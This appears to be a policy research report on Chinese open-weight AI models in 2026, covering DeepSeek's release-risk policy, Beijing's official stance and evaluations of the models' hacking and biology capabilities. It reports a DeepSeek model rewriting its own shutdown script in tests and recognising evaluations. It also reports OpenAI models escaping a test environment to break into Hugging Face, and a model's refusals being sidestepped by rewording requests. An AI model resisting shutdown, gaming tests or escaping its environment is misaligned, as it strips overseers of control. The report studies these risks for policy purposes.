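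Alibaba later kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed too. Webster thinks the most likely explanation is commercial. Alibaba is a huge cloud provider, so it has more servers than a startup to run models for customers, and it wants those customers to buy its other services. With Qwen 3.8, it went back to publishing weights for its "Max" models, but like Moonshot, it now seeks a share of the revenue from outside companies that sell access to them. These terms may have made the old dispute easier to settle, since Alibaba can publish a model and still collect fees from the businesses that host it.

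Alibaba closed its best model and then opened the next one. Official encouragement can't explain the change, because officials were praising openness the whole time. Revenue explains it much better. But companies may be free to choose only because officials have already decided that either choice is acceptable. The companies' different choices therefore show that Beijing did not dictate each release, though it may still have considered the risks.

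### What officials reviewed before a release

China's filing rules apply to AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By April 2025 the register contained 3,739 tools from about 2,353 firms and was growing by 250 to 300 a month, or about a dozen every working day, according to a news item on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Officials could hardly have tested whether each one could help someone make a pathogen, although they may have examined the leading models more closely. They often gave rejected applicants little explanation, so outsiders can't easily tell what they were looking for.

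A company that uploads model weights is not necessarily offering a service to the public. MEXC mentions exemptions for open-source AI and a paper that warns they could create risks if officials don't manage them carefully. It is unclear how much the exemptions help small developers, because the definition of a covered service is vague. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the companies with the most to gain from light rules, argued that leading AI firms should adopt independent verification.

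No published rule before mid-2026 seems to have required a review of weights before their release. Legal scholars were still proposing such a rule, which suggests that the law did not already require review. They favoured tiered governance (分级管理), with light rules for ordinary open models, security review for frontier models and no open release for the most sensitive ones. Cheung and Wang wrote in August 2026 that the idea was gaining support but had not yet become law.

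Officials could also learn about a model by using it, since the leading developers offer their models as hosted services, often before releasing the weights. Moonshot, for instance, sold hosted access to K3 for eleven days before the weights came out, which gave any alarmed official time to call the company. ChinaTalk's writers disagreed about whether regulators know what models can do, and no public record shows whether anyone in government examined K3 in that time.

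### DeepSeek's risk policy

DeepSeek has given the most detailed account of how a Chinese developer might decide for itself whether to release a model's weights. On 3 December 2026, it posted a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk", which some developers took as a sign that it might stop publishing weights. The file disappeared the next day. 观察者网 then described its contents from copies that users had saved, but gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have wanted to correct the document or calm the reaction, or an official may have objected. Without an explanation, outsiders cannot be sure that the policy is in force.

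Under the policy, DeepSeek approves hosting and open-weight release separately. A model safe enough for its website and API does not automatically qualify for download, as ChinaTechNews explains. The company assesses both channels for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale, or swaying people who make high-stakes decisions. Loss of control includes a model improving itself autonomously.

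In each field, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards in that channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In 刘's example, a model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so is a different case from one that also shows the inclination.

The evaluators then compare the model field by field with existing open-weight and frontier models to assign it one of three levels, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

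| Level in one field | Capability in that field | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that finds a sufficient, internally documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

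A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek would not accept, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk left after mitigation. At L2, the company prioritises mitigations that still work once the weights are public. 程 describes some candidates, such as checking and filtering the training data and using further training to make the model safer. DeepSeek also relies on licence terms that forbid the harms it has identified. After release, it monitors public reports and research and accepts complaints through a contact channel.

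Testing each model considered for open release with its external safeguards removed is better than testing only the hosted version, but an attacker can also fine-tune the weights, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. The published accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention fine-tuning as part of its tests, so they could still miss what a determined user could do with a model after removing its built-in refusals.

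The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* adds that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary, but the published accounts mention no requirement to do so. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek keeps its safety evaluators organisationally independent of the people who manage releases. That should help the evaluators resist pressure to hurry, although the committee above them includes the managers and product staff who have most to gain from a release. None of the accounts describes a government official approving anything.

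DeepSeek promised a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. The card would list the risks the company had assessed, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for the release. But DeepSeek did not commit to publishing the full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. Outsiders would learn that the company considered the margin sufficient but could not check how large it was. If DeepSeek decided against releasing a model in any form, outsiders might never hear of it.

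### A model that is dangerous in only one field

Suppose DeepSeek trains a model that matches the best closed models at cyberattacks but is weaker than the best open-weight models in the other three fields. It would be at L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for the other three. Its overall benchmark score might be well below the frontier.

DeepSeek could still offer the model through its website and API if it judged that filters and account controls made the cyber risk acceptable there. But the L3 rating alone rules out releasing the weights, because the model's weakness in biology doesn't reduce the risk from its hacking ability.

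The evaluators would retest the model with its filters off, then estimate the danger, including how much of it this release adds. DeepSeek could not easily argue that attackers already have an equally capable model, because a model that matches the frontier in hacking will usually be better at it than any existing open-weight model. Its marginal risk may therefore be large.

The committee could approve the release if the analysis found a large enough safety margin. According to 凤凰网科技, a Chinese technology news service, DeepSeek could pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability if the remaining risk were unacceptable. Removing the capability might make the model less useful to programmers, because finding and repairing security flaws takes much of the same skill as exploiting them.

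If DeepSeek waited a year, American models might move ahead and another Chinese company might publish a model that is better at hacking. DeepSeek's model, though unchanged, would then be at L1 in all four fields and need only routine evaluation. Its rating would fall even if defenders had repaired none of the flaws it can find. In biology, a model could likewise drop from L3 to L1 while remaining almost as dangerous as before.

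DeepSeek plans to record the cumulative contribution of its releases, which could expose this problem. But the policy doesn't require a red-line analysis at L1, so the company might never act on what it records. Under these levels, DeepSeek's strictest rule also doesn't apply to a model that trails the frontier in every field, however dangerous that model is.

### Where the red lines came from

DeepSeek based its red-line analysis on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which Concordia AI published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. 观察者网 reports that the analysis covers five types of red line across the four fields. It defines each risk by where people deploy the model, who or what poses the threat, and what the model makes possible.

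DeepSeek controls the setting and the users only when it hosts a model, so a model that stays within a red line as a service could cross it as a download.

DeepSeek also hired Concordia AI to evaluate one of its V4 models, and the results came out about a week before the policy. This gives a group of safety specialists unusual influence over a leading Chinese developer. But DeepSeek relied on Concordia AI for the framework behind its red lines as well, so an evaluation by someone else would be a useful check.

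The framework is not a legal requirement, and neither were the promises that Chinese companies had made two years earlier. On 24 December 2024, 17 firms, including DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, endorsed AI Safety Commitments from an industry alliance. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, they agreed to fund safety teams, test their models by trying to break them, strengthen the security of their data and systems, allow more outside oversight, and support research on frontier safety.

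Carnegie Endowment (2025) found these promises strongly similar to those that AI companies, three of them Chinese, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Concordia AI noted that the Seoul signatories put more emphasis on defining when a risk becomes critical. DeepSeek's policy moves closer to the Seoul approach because it ties specific conditions to specific levels of capability.

The Chinese commitments were partly a state project. The alliance works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. The academy asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and the data they used in safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. Concordia AI took this as a sign that the organisers were serious about companies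 keeping their promises.

So people close to the ministry were asking about dangerous capabilities more than a year before K3. That is some evidence against indifference, but the commitments could not be enforced, and permission to publish weights did not depend on how companies answered the reporting request. DeepSeek and Alibaba also did not match OpenAI's published testing of gpt-oss that summer, despite the commitments.

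### Why the companies became more cautious

DeepSeek published its policy after several other Chinese developers had become more careful. Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.3's weights, and Moonshot had said it filtered K3.1 Pro's training data. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent had recently announced measures to reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models because of the risks of releasing the weights. Five companies took such steps in about four months, which suggests a common cause.

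Official pressure is one possible explanation. After the Commerce Ministry's reported meetings with developers and its October draft, companies that expected new rules had a reason to show that they could manage the risks themselves. But the ministry's known concerns were overseas access and the loss of Chinese technology, so a company that wanted only to satisfy the ministry would have little reason to test its models for manipulation or loss of control. DeepSeek also removed the policy within a day, which makes it less likely that officials had approved the text beforehand, although an official may have objected afterwards.

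The companies may also have had foreign customers and regulators in mind. Li's remark about the American market shows that Z.ai thought a lot about distrust of Chinese suppliers. A published evaluation could reassure a foreign bank or hospital that wanted to run the weights itself, though ChinaTechNews warns that organisations subject to the European Union's AI Act may still need to do their own tests. "Systemic risk" is a term from that law, and the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out nearly the same four risks as DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have taken its categories from the code, but it could equally have taken them from the Chinese framework.

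The developers' own opinions are harder to observe. In a document about how its models work, DeepSeek describes itself as a research team that explores AGI and follows an open-source approach. People trying to build AGI may well worry about losing control of it without prompting from officials. They could also have been following American competitors. 刘 places the policy shortly after OpenAI described how it manages risk throughout a model's life, and after Anthropic's chief executive proposed limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

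DeepSeek apparently completed an evaluation of frontier risks before it said anything about the work in public. Digitimes attributes this to a South China Morning Post report based on unnamed sources. The evaluation's scope and timing are unknown, and DeepSeek did not comment. If the report is right, the company had some reason to test its models besides impressing customers, since it kept the work to itself.

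Experts told Digitimes that Beijing is wary of AI's dangers, and that Chinese companies therefore keep quiet about risk to avoid damaging market confidence. Sarah Sun, who runs the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which regularly publish risk assessments, partly to support their fundraising. The experts' account weakens the argument that Chinese developers must be neglecting safety if they publish so few evaluations. It also makes DeepSeek's decision to publish a policy more surprising, unless the company had begun to see a commercial benefit in openness about risk. Fundraising may have been a motive, since DeepSeek's founder was speaking to investors in 2026.

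Official pressure probably explains some of the new caution about hacking, because the companies acted after the ministry began discussing limits. DeepSeek's attention to biology, manipulation and loss of control fits its staff's own concerns or foreign expectations better than it fits official pressure. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much each influence mattered, or whether DeepSeek would follow its policy if a delay became expensive. 刘 has the same doubt about safety promises across the industry.

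Webster suggests that a company might decide on its own that a model isn't safe to publish. Alibaba has already kept models closed, probably to make money. If DeepSeek holds back the weights of its next flagship model, the decision could have come from its ethics committee or its sales staff, though observers may take it as proof that Beijing has become worried.

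## How dangerous the released models have been

How much Beijing's tolerance reveals depends on how dangerous Kimi K3 and the other released models are. American, British and Chinese evaluators have tested several of them, mostly for hacking ability, less often for biological risk and least often for loss of control.

### Kimi K3 and hacking

Two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

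One of the tests, ExploitBench, requires a model to turn a known flaw in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser into a working attack. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, and at the last stage it can run any code on the target machine. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The top American models reached the last stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 reached it on none.

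The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the leading American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the evaluators concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. Real networks are harder because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

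K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these offensive tasks. The evaluators had turned off the outer filters on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public gets them with the filters on. The results therefore measure K3's gap in skill, but they overstate its gap with what an ordinary criminal can get from an American company. They are also preliminary, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the two institutes could run.

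### GLM-5.2 and the comparison with Mythos

In late June, the Wall Street Journal reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding software flaws, according to *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (Asokan, 2026). Two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, had tested GLM-5.2, and eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes their results. Semgrep tested how well models detect one common web flaw that lets a user open someone else's records. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, scored 37% and 28% in two configurations, and Semgrep's specialised system scored between 53% and 61%. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges, while Claude Opus solved 35 with the help of Graphistry's software.

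These results suggest that GLM-5.2 was competitive with the American models most programmers were using. They don't show that it matched Mythos, because eWeek compared it with Claude Code and Claude Opus.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the Chinese model directly with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. On a set of 285 difficult security puzzles, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% and Mythos Preview scored 65.6%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

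GLM-5.2 may still have been close to Mythos at finding flaws, since ExploitBench supplies the flaw and tests only what a model can do with it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.2's successor, which roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but trailed it at exploiting them. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding and confirming flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 78% for Mythos 5. But GLM-5.3 had more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score in about two months, so Mythos's lead in building attacks might not last long.

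GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how a request was worded. It refused most of the openly malicious requests in CAISI's set of 30, but it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve much the same work without the stated bad intent. CAISI treats these results as a lower limit on how easy the model is to misuse, because people who download the model can remove its safeguards.

### The lag behind American models

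CAISI had already found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. That November it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model so far, but still behind the leading American models. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that in 2026 CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier.

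UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking. It matches an open-weight model with an earlier closed model that has similar scores, then counts the months between the two releases. Using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, it found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

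| Chinese model | What the evaluator compared | Similar American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall ability (CAISI) | Not named | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Short hacking tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
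| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Simulated networks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights November 2026 | New simulated networks (UK AISI) | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 5 months |

The common estimate of six months is thus about right for overall ability and slightly too long for hacking.

The last row matters most. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, which have stronger defences than the one the institute used for K3. No open-weight model had reached this level before. The institute thinks the gap between open and closed models has roughly held, so open models have become more dangerous because the whole field has advanced.

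Moonshot had filtered K3.1 Pro's training data to prevent this, and said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81% on the company's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a version without the filtering. The filtering reduced the score by about a tenth, but K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than K3. The British result is consistent with the company's promise, since K3.1 Pro did not pass the frontier, but it also shows that Moonshot can keep that promise and still release a model that is good at hacking.

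On these networks, then, China had a model equivalent to Mythos by November, and anyone could download it. The measured-risk reading could still be right if serious testing and safeguards came before the release. The filtering was a modest safeguard. Because K3.1 Pro was much stronger than K3, Beijing's tolerance of it is better evidence of how concerned Beijing is.

### Biological weapons

The first widely used comparisons of Chinese models on biology came from OpenAI, which tested DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 as baselines while preparing to release gpt-oss in 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that all three seemed able to bring together information relevant to every stage of creating a biological threat. OpenAI gave its own models a web browser and additional training for the test, but not the Chinese ones, so the results may understate what a determined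 user could do with the Chinese models.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a broader comparison. In November, the American company Reflection tested Beam, its first open-weight model, alongside twelve other open models, most of them Chinese. Four of the tests consisted of questions about laboratory biology.

| Test | Human expert reference | Kimi K3 | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
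| Routine molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% | Kimi K3 |
| Research problems needing rare expertise | 14% | 47.9% | Kimi K3 |
| Practical virology | 21.1% | 50.5% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% |
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 60% | Beam, 61% |

On the pathogen questions, all 13 models beat the human reference, and the lowest model score was 48.3%. In most of the tests, the experts answered questions matched to their own fields, so the models often outscored specialists in their own subjects. K3 also scored highest, at 46.2%, on a computer-based task that tests whether a model could disguise DNA orders so that suppliers' safety checks miss them. That task had only ten cases, other AI models graded it, and nobody tested the results in a laboratory.

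The Chinese models also answered most of the dangerous biology questions they were given. Reflection gave each model 398 high-risk biology requests that models should refuse. A small model called Muse Glimmer refused 77.1%, Beam 64.6% and OpenAI's gpt-oss 61.3%. Every other model, including all the Chinese ones, refused 35.9% or less. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

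But making a weapon takes more than knowing the answers. Reflection recruited 20 people without scientific training and gave each five hours to plan on paper how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Eight of the ten who used K3 and nine of the ten who used Beam scored zero, and Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

That conclusion is stronger than the trial allows. One K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of the group's total. Reflection treats this person as an outlier, but catastrophic misuse takes only one person who succeeds, so this is the result that most needs explaining. With ten people in each group, the trial is too small to show whether K3 made the difference or the participant was unusually capable. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it compares two models but cannot measure what either adds to ordinary internet searching. It also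 doesn't measure how much K3 would help people with some laboratory training, who could make better use of a model that outscores specialists.

The evidence on biology is therefore worrying but incomplete. Chinese open models have more of the relevant knowledge than most experts and seldom refuse to provide it, but no public study shows that they have enabled anyone to do dangerous laboratory work that the person could not do before.

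### The model that rewrote its shutdown script

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) is the most detailed public test of a Chinese open model for loss of control. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment but did not design the tests and could not change the findings. Concordia AI tested the model through an API, with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with an earlier V4, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

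In shutdown tests of this kind, a model works on a task while a script on the same computer is set to switch it off, and evaluators check whether the model tampers with the script. The DeepSeek model rewrote the script in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), another Chinese safety group had found a month earlier that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring.

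This is a warning sign for loss of control, but it is far from actual loss of control. A model that edits a file in a test has resisted one weak control, and its operators can still cut the power. Concordia AI found that the same model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, and it would need such abilities to escape people trying to stop it. The test is therefore better evidence of what the model tends to do than of whether it could escape control.

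The 40% figure is also uncertain. Concordia AI found that the model often recognised it was being tested, particularly on the shutdown benchmark, and advised caution about the results. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to near American levels within a few months. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may treat the script as part of a puzzle and interfere more, so the figure could be too low or too high. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave.

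The results without guardrails are the relevant ones for a downloaded copy, for both misuse and loss of control. When attackers tried to get around the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 of those points.

Concordia AI nevertheless rated the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas it tested. Under DeepSeek's December policy, that rating would place the model at the lowest of the three levels, where the weights need only routine evaluation. A tendency to resist shutdown would not by itself move the model to a higher level.

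### Marginal risk

Marginal risk counts only the harm that a release adds, so its size depends on what attackers could already use.

K3 was clearly more capable at cyberattacks than earlier open models, though for a criminal who already had GLM-5.2 it was only a moderately better tool. In the joint assessment, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 stopped at step 11 of the simulated attack on average, and K3 got six steps further. The evaluators list only closed models as having completed the attack before K3.

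K3 was much worse at hacking than the best American models, but an attacker can use those models only through companies that filter requests and close accounts. Someone whom Anthropic or OpenAI had blocked would therefore gain far more from K3 than a comparison of test scores suggests.

The lag also reduces marginal risk by giving defenders what the British institute calls preparation time. If American companies' closed models reach a dangerous level of hacking ability five months before downloadable models do, defenders have five months to use the closed models to find and repair flaws. This helps only organisations that can get access to the closed models and install repairs quickly, and it does little against a pathogen.

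American developers now use Chinese models as a standard for judging their own open releases. OpenAI judged gpt-oss partly against Chinese models, and according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), it gave this kind of comparison more weight than it had for earlier releases. A year later, Reflection used K3 as the baseline in its novice trial and judged that Beam's contribution to biological weapons was "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline".

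### Hardware, prices and the Z.ai engineer's claim

The Z.ai engineer argued that publication changes little because few people can run the largest models at a threatening scale, and because the United States, which can, already has better ones.

The point about the United States holds up well. In the American and British government assessments, the best American models were well ahead of K3 and GLM-5.2 at hacking, so the US government had little to gain from either. Whether few others can run the models depends largely on the cost, which the tests suggest is low. The British institute estimated that a full-length run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. K3 costs about twice as much per task as GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index. K3 completed the attack once in ten runs, which would cost roughly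 $900 at that ratio.

These prices are for hosted access, and a host can still notice an attacker and close the account. But Willison found nine companies offering GLM-5.2 through one marketplace, so an attacker would have other hosts to try. An attacker who wants to avoid these hosts needs their own copy of the model and the hardware to run it. That is a serious obstacle for K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. GLM-5.2 is much smaller, and CAISI ran it on cloud servers in a compressed form that takes about one byte per parameter. GLM-5.3, which has the same architecture, has 753 billion parameters, so a compressed copy needs about 750 gigabytes of memory. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes, and companies rent out such servers by the hour.

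Smaller versions lower the barrier further. Z.ai has published a 320-billion-parameter model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a licence that allows almost any use. Smaller models are usually somewhat worse at hacking, but they may be almost as good at biology. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 60% on Reflection's pathogen questions, the same as K3. Someone seeking laboratory advice needs answers to perhaps a few hundred questions, so the engineer's point about scale hardly applies.

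Z.ai's own conduct also fits poorly with the claim that publication changed little. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and limited early access to selected security partners, which it would have had no reason to do if the claim were true. The engineer was largely right about K3 and hacking in July, but the claim is much less convincing for K3.1 Pro and was probably never true for biology.

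### Defensive uses

Open models also help people defend computer systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading American models, but their guardrails blocked its requests, so it used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. Filters meant to stop attackers can also block defenders, but defenders who have a model's weights can run it without a provider's permission.

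Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical. It says some were in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. Z.ai has offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Moonshot makes a similar case for older software that few people inspect.

Much of this work does not require published weights. Z.ai can run its scans on its own servers, and it gave its security partners early access to GLM-5.3. Publication mainly helps organisations that cannot send their code to an outside company, or whose provider refuses to help, as Hugging Face's did. It helps attackers at the same time. Axios reports that researchers had recently found open-source AI agents being used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, though it does not say which models ran them. After GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's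 president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His company sells closed models, but the warning is reasonable for systems whose owners are slow to install security updates.

### What officials in Beijing could have known

Most of these results come from Western evaluators, and there is no public record of Chinese officials receiving them before a release. Officials could have read the joint assessment of K3 before the weights were released, since it came out four days earlier and the South China Morning Post reported it the next day. But CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after Z.ai released the model, and Reflection published its biology results about four months after K3's weights were released.

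Chinese institutions had done some testing of their own. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, measured what models know about biological hazards and whether they refuse to share it. Officials had easy access to that laboratory, but it is unknown whether they asked it about K3. Concordia AI's results on DeepSeek's August model appeared in late November. Some foreign figures were also available in Chinese. In September, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a translation of Remler's *Red Lines*, reported that DeepSeek R1 had scored 38.6% on a virology test on which human experts averaged 22.6%.

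Officials are known to have been alarmed by Mythos, so they had reason to look at hacking first. In July they could read in the joint assessment that K3 was far behind the American models at hacking, but it gave no information about whether K3 could help someone make a pathogen. Before K3.1 Pro's weights were released, the main public evidence on its hacking ability was Moonshot's own test, which showed that the filtering had partly worked. The British comparison with Mythos 5 appeared about a month after the release.

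## What Chinese official texts say about open-weight risk

No public record shows what officials thought of K3 or any other single model, but Chinese leaders, regulators and state-funded scholars have said a good deal about AI risk in general. A speech by Xi Jinping has the most political authority but, unlike regulations, does not legally bind companies. Technical frameworks written with a regulator's guidance rank below both, followed by experts' remarks at official events and individual scholars' articles.

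Warnings about open models are rarer the higher one goes in this ranking.

| Text | Authority | On open models |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | Highest political authority, no legal force | One line in favour of open source |
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Binding on companies that offer AI services | No apparent duty to submit weights for review |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Guidance from a standards committee | A warning that open models help criminals |
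| Roundtable at the Supreme People's Court, May 2026 | Experts' views at an official event | A proposal for three tiers, with the most sensitive technology closed |
| Model AI law 3.0, March 2025 | Scholars' draft | Easier copyright rules for open models |
| Huang Li's article, 2026 | One scholar's proposal | A ban on weights that could aid weapons or hacking |

### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

In 2026, Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) provides an English translation of his address there with 29 footnotes, and calls it Xi's most in-depth discussion of AI to date.

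The first of Xi's four main points was about openness and innovation. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he urged listeners to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He said nothing more about open source. Sheehan reads the line as a restatement of existing policy, because China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative contained a very similar one. Sheehan had expected a stronger endorsement if Beijing were fully committed to open release, since open models are China's best selling point with the developing countries Xi was addressing.

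The Chinese phrase, 开源开放 ("open source and openness"), is also loose. It dates from the national AI plan of 2017, when few people were thinking about language models. The Strategist found that state media used it before ChatGPT for cloud computing and data sets, among other things, and that Xinhua applied it to AI chip design in March 2026. Beijing could therefore forbid the release of a frontier model's weights and still claim to be following Xi's line. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, draws the same conclusion. The chair's statement from a high-level meeting at the conference also left room for closed models. It called an open-source ecosystem an important path to inclusive development, but asked governments to respect companies' own choices on matters such as intellectual property.

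Chinese companies may have heard a firmer message in Xi's speech. Two days later, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, and The Strategist says Xi's call for openness was probably the reason. The timing supports that reading, but Alibaba also had a commercial motive, because it now seeks fees from outside hosts. In ChinaTalk, Lily Ottinger thought Xi was reassuring researchers who feared a crackdown like the one on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, while Aqib Zakaria suspected he was telling companies that wanted to close their models not to.

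Xi's second point was that countries should be more aware of risk and keep AI "secure and controllable". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and measures against malicious use. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group notes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it briefly among other topics. She attributes the change to the progress of Chinese models, which has made the dangers seem less distant.

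In the same passage Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Sheehan reads this as a dig at the United States. It also makes a Chinese ban on open weights more awkward, because Beijing would have to explain why its own security reasons were more legitimate than Washington's.

Near the end of the speech, Xi quoted an old saying that wise people adapt to changing circumstances. He then remarked on AI's "staggering speed" and called for constant refinement of measures "to forestall loss of control". Sheehan thinks the saying may mean that the speech described the current plan, which could change with the technology. In his more literal translation of Xi's next sentence, faster progress in AI requires more precise regulation and quicker improvement of the measures against loss of control. The official English translation partly loses this link.

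Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk traced the saying to *Discourses on Salt and Iron*, a record of court debates from about 81 BC. Those debates were largely about how much the state should take from mostly private industries, so the quotation may be as much about controlling companies as about dangerous machines.

Webster argues that the speech reflects a tension between development and security that Beijing has not resolved. Xi said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security is a precondition of development. Chinese leaders admit that the two can conflict, but insist on having both. This fits the measured-risk reading. So does Xi's phrase 安全底线, which Sheehan would translate as "safety bottom-line", since a bottom line is a kind of threshold. But Xi did not say where that threshold lies or whether any open model had come near it.

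### Safety, security and control

The Chinese word 安全 (ānquán) means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking specialists usually use "safety" for accidents and unintended behaviour, and "security" for attackers and threats to the state. Official translators are not very consistent. They use "safety" in the title of the AI Safety Governance Framework and "security" in its principle of "equal emphasis on development and security". A Chinese official who promises AI 安全 may be thinking of a pathogen, a hacked power station, a forbidden political opinion or a shortage of foreign chips.

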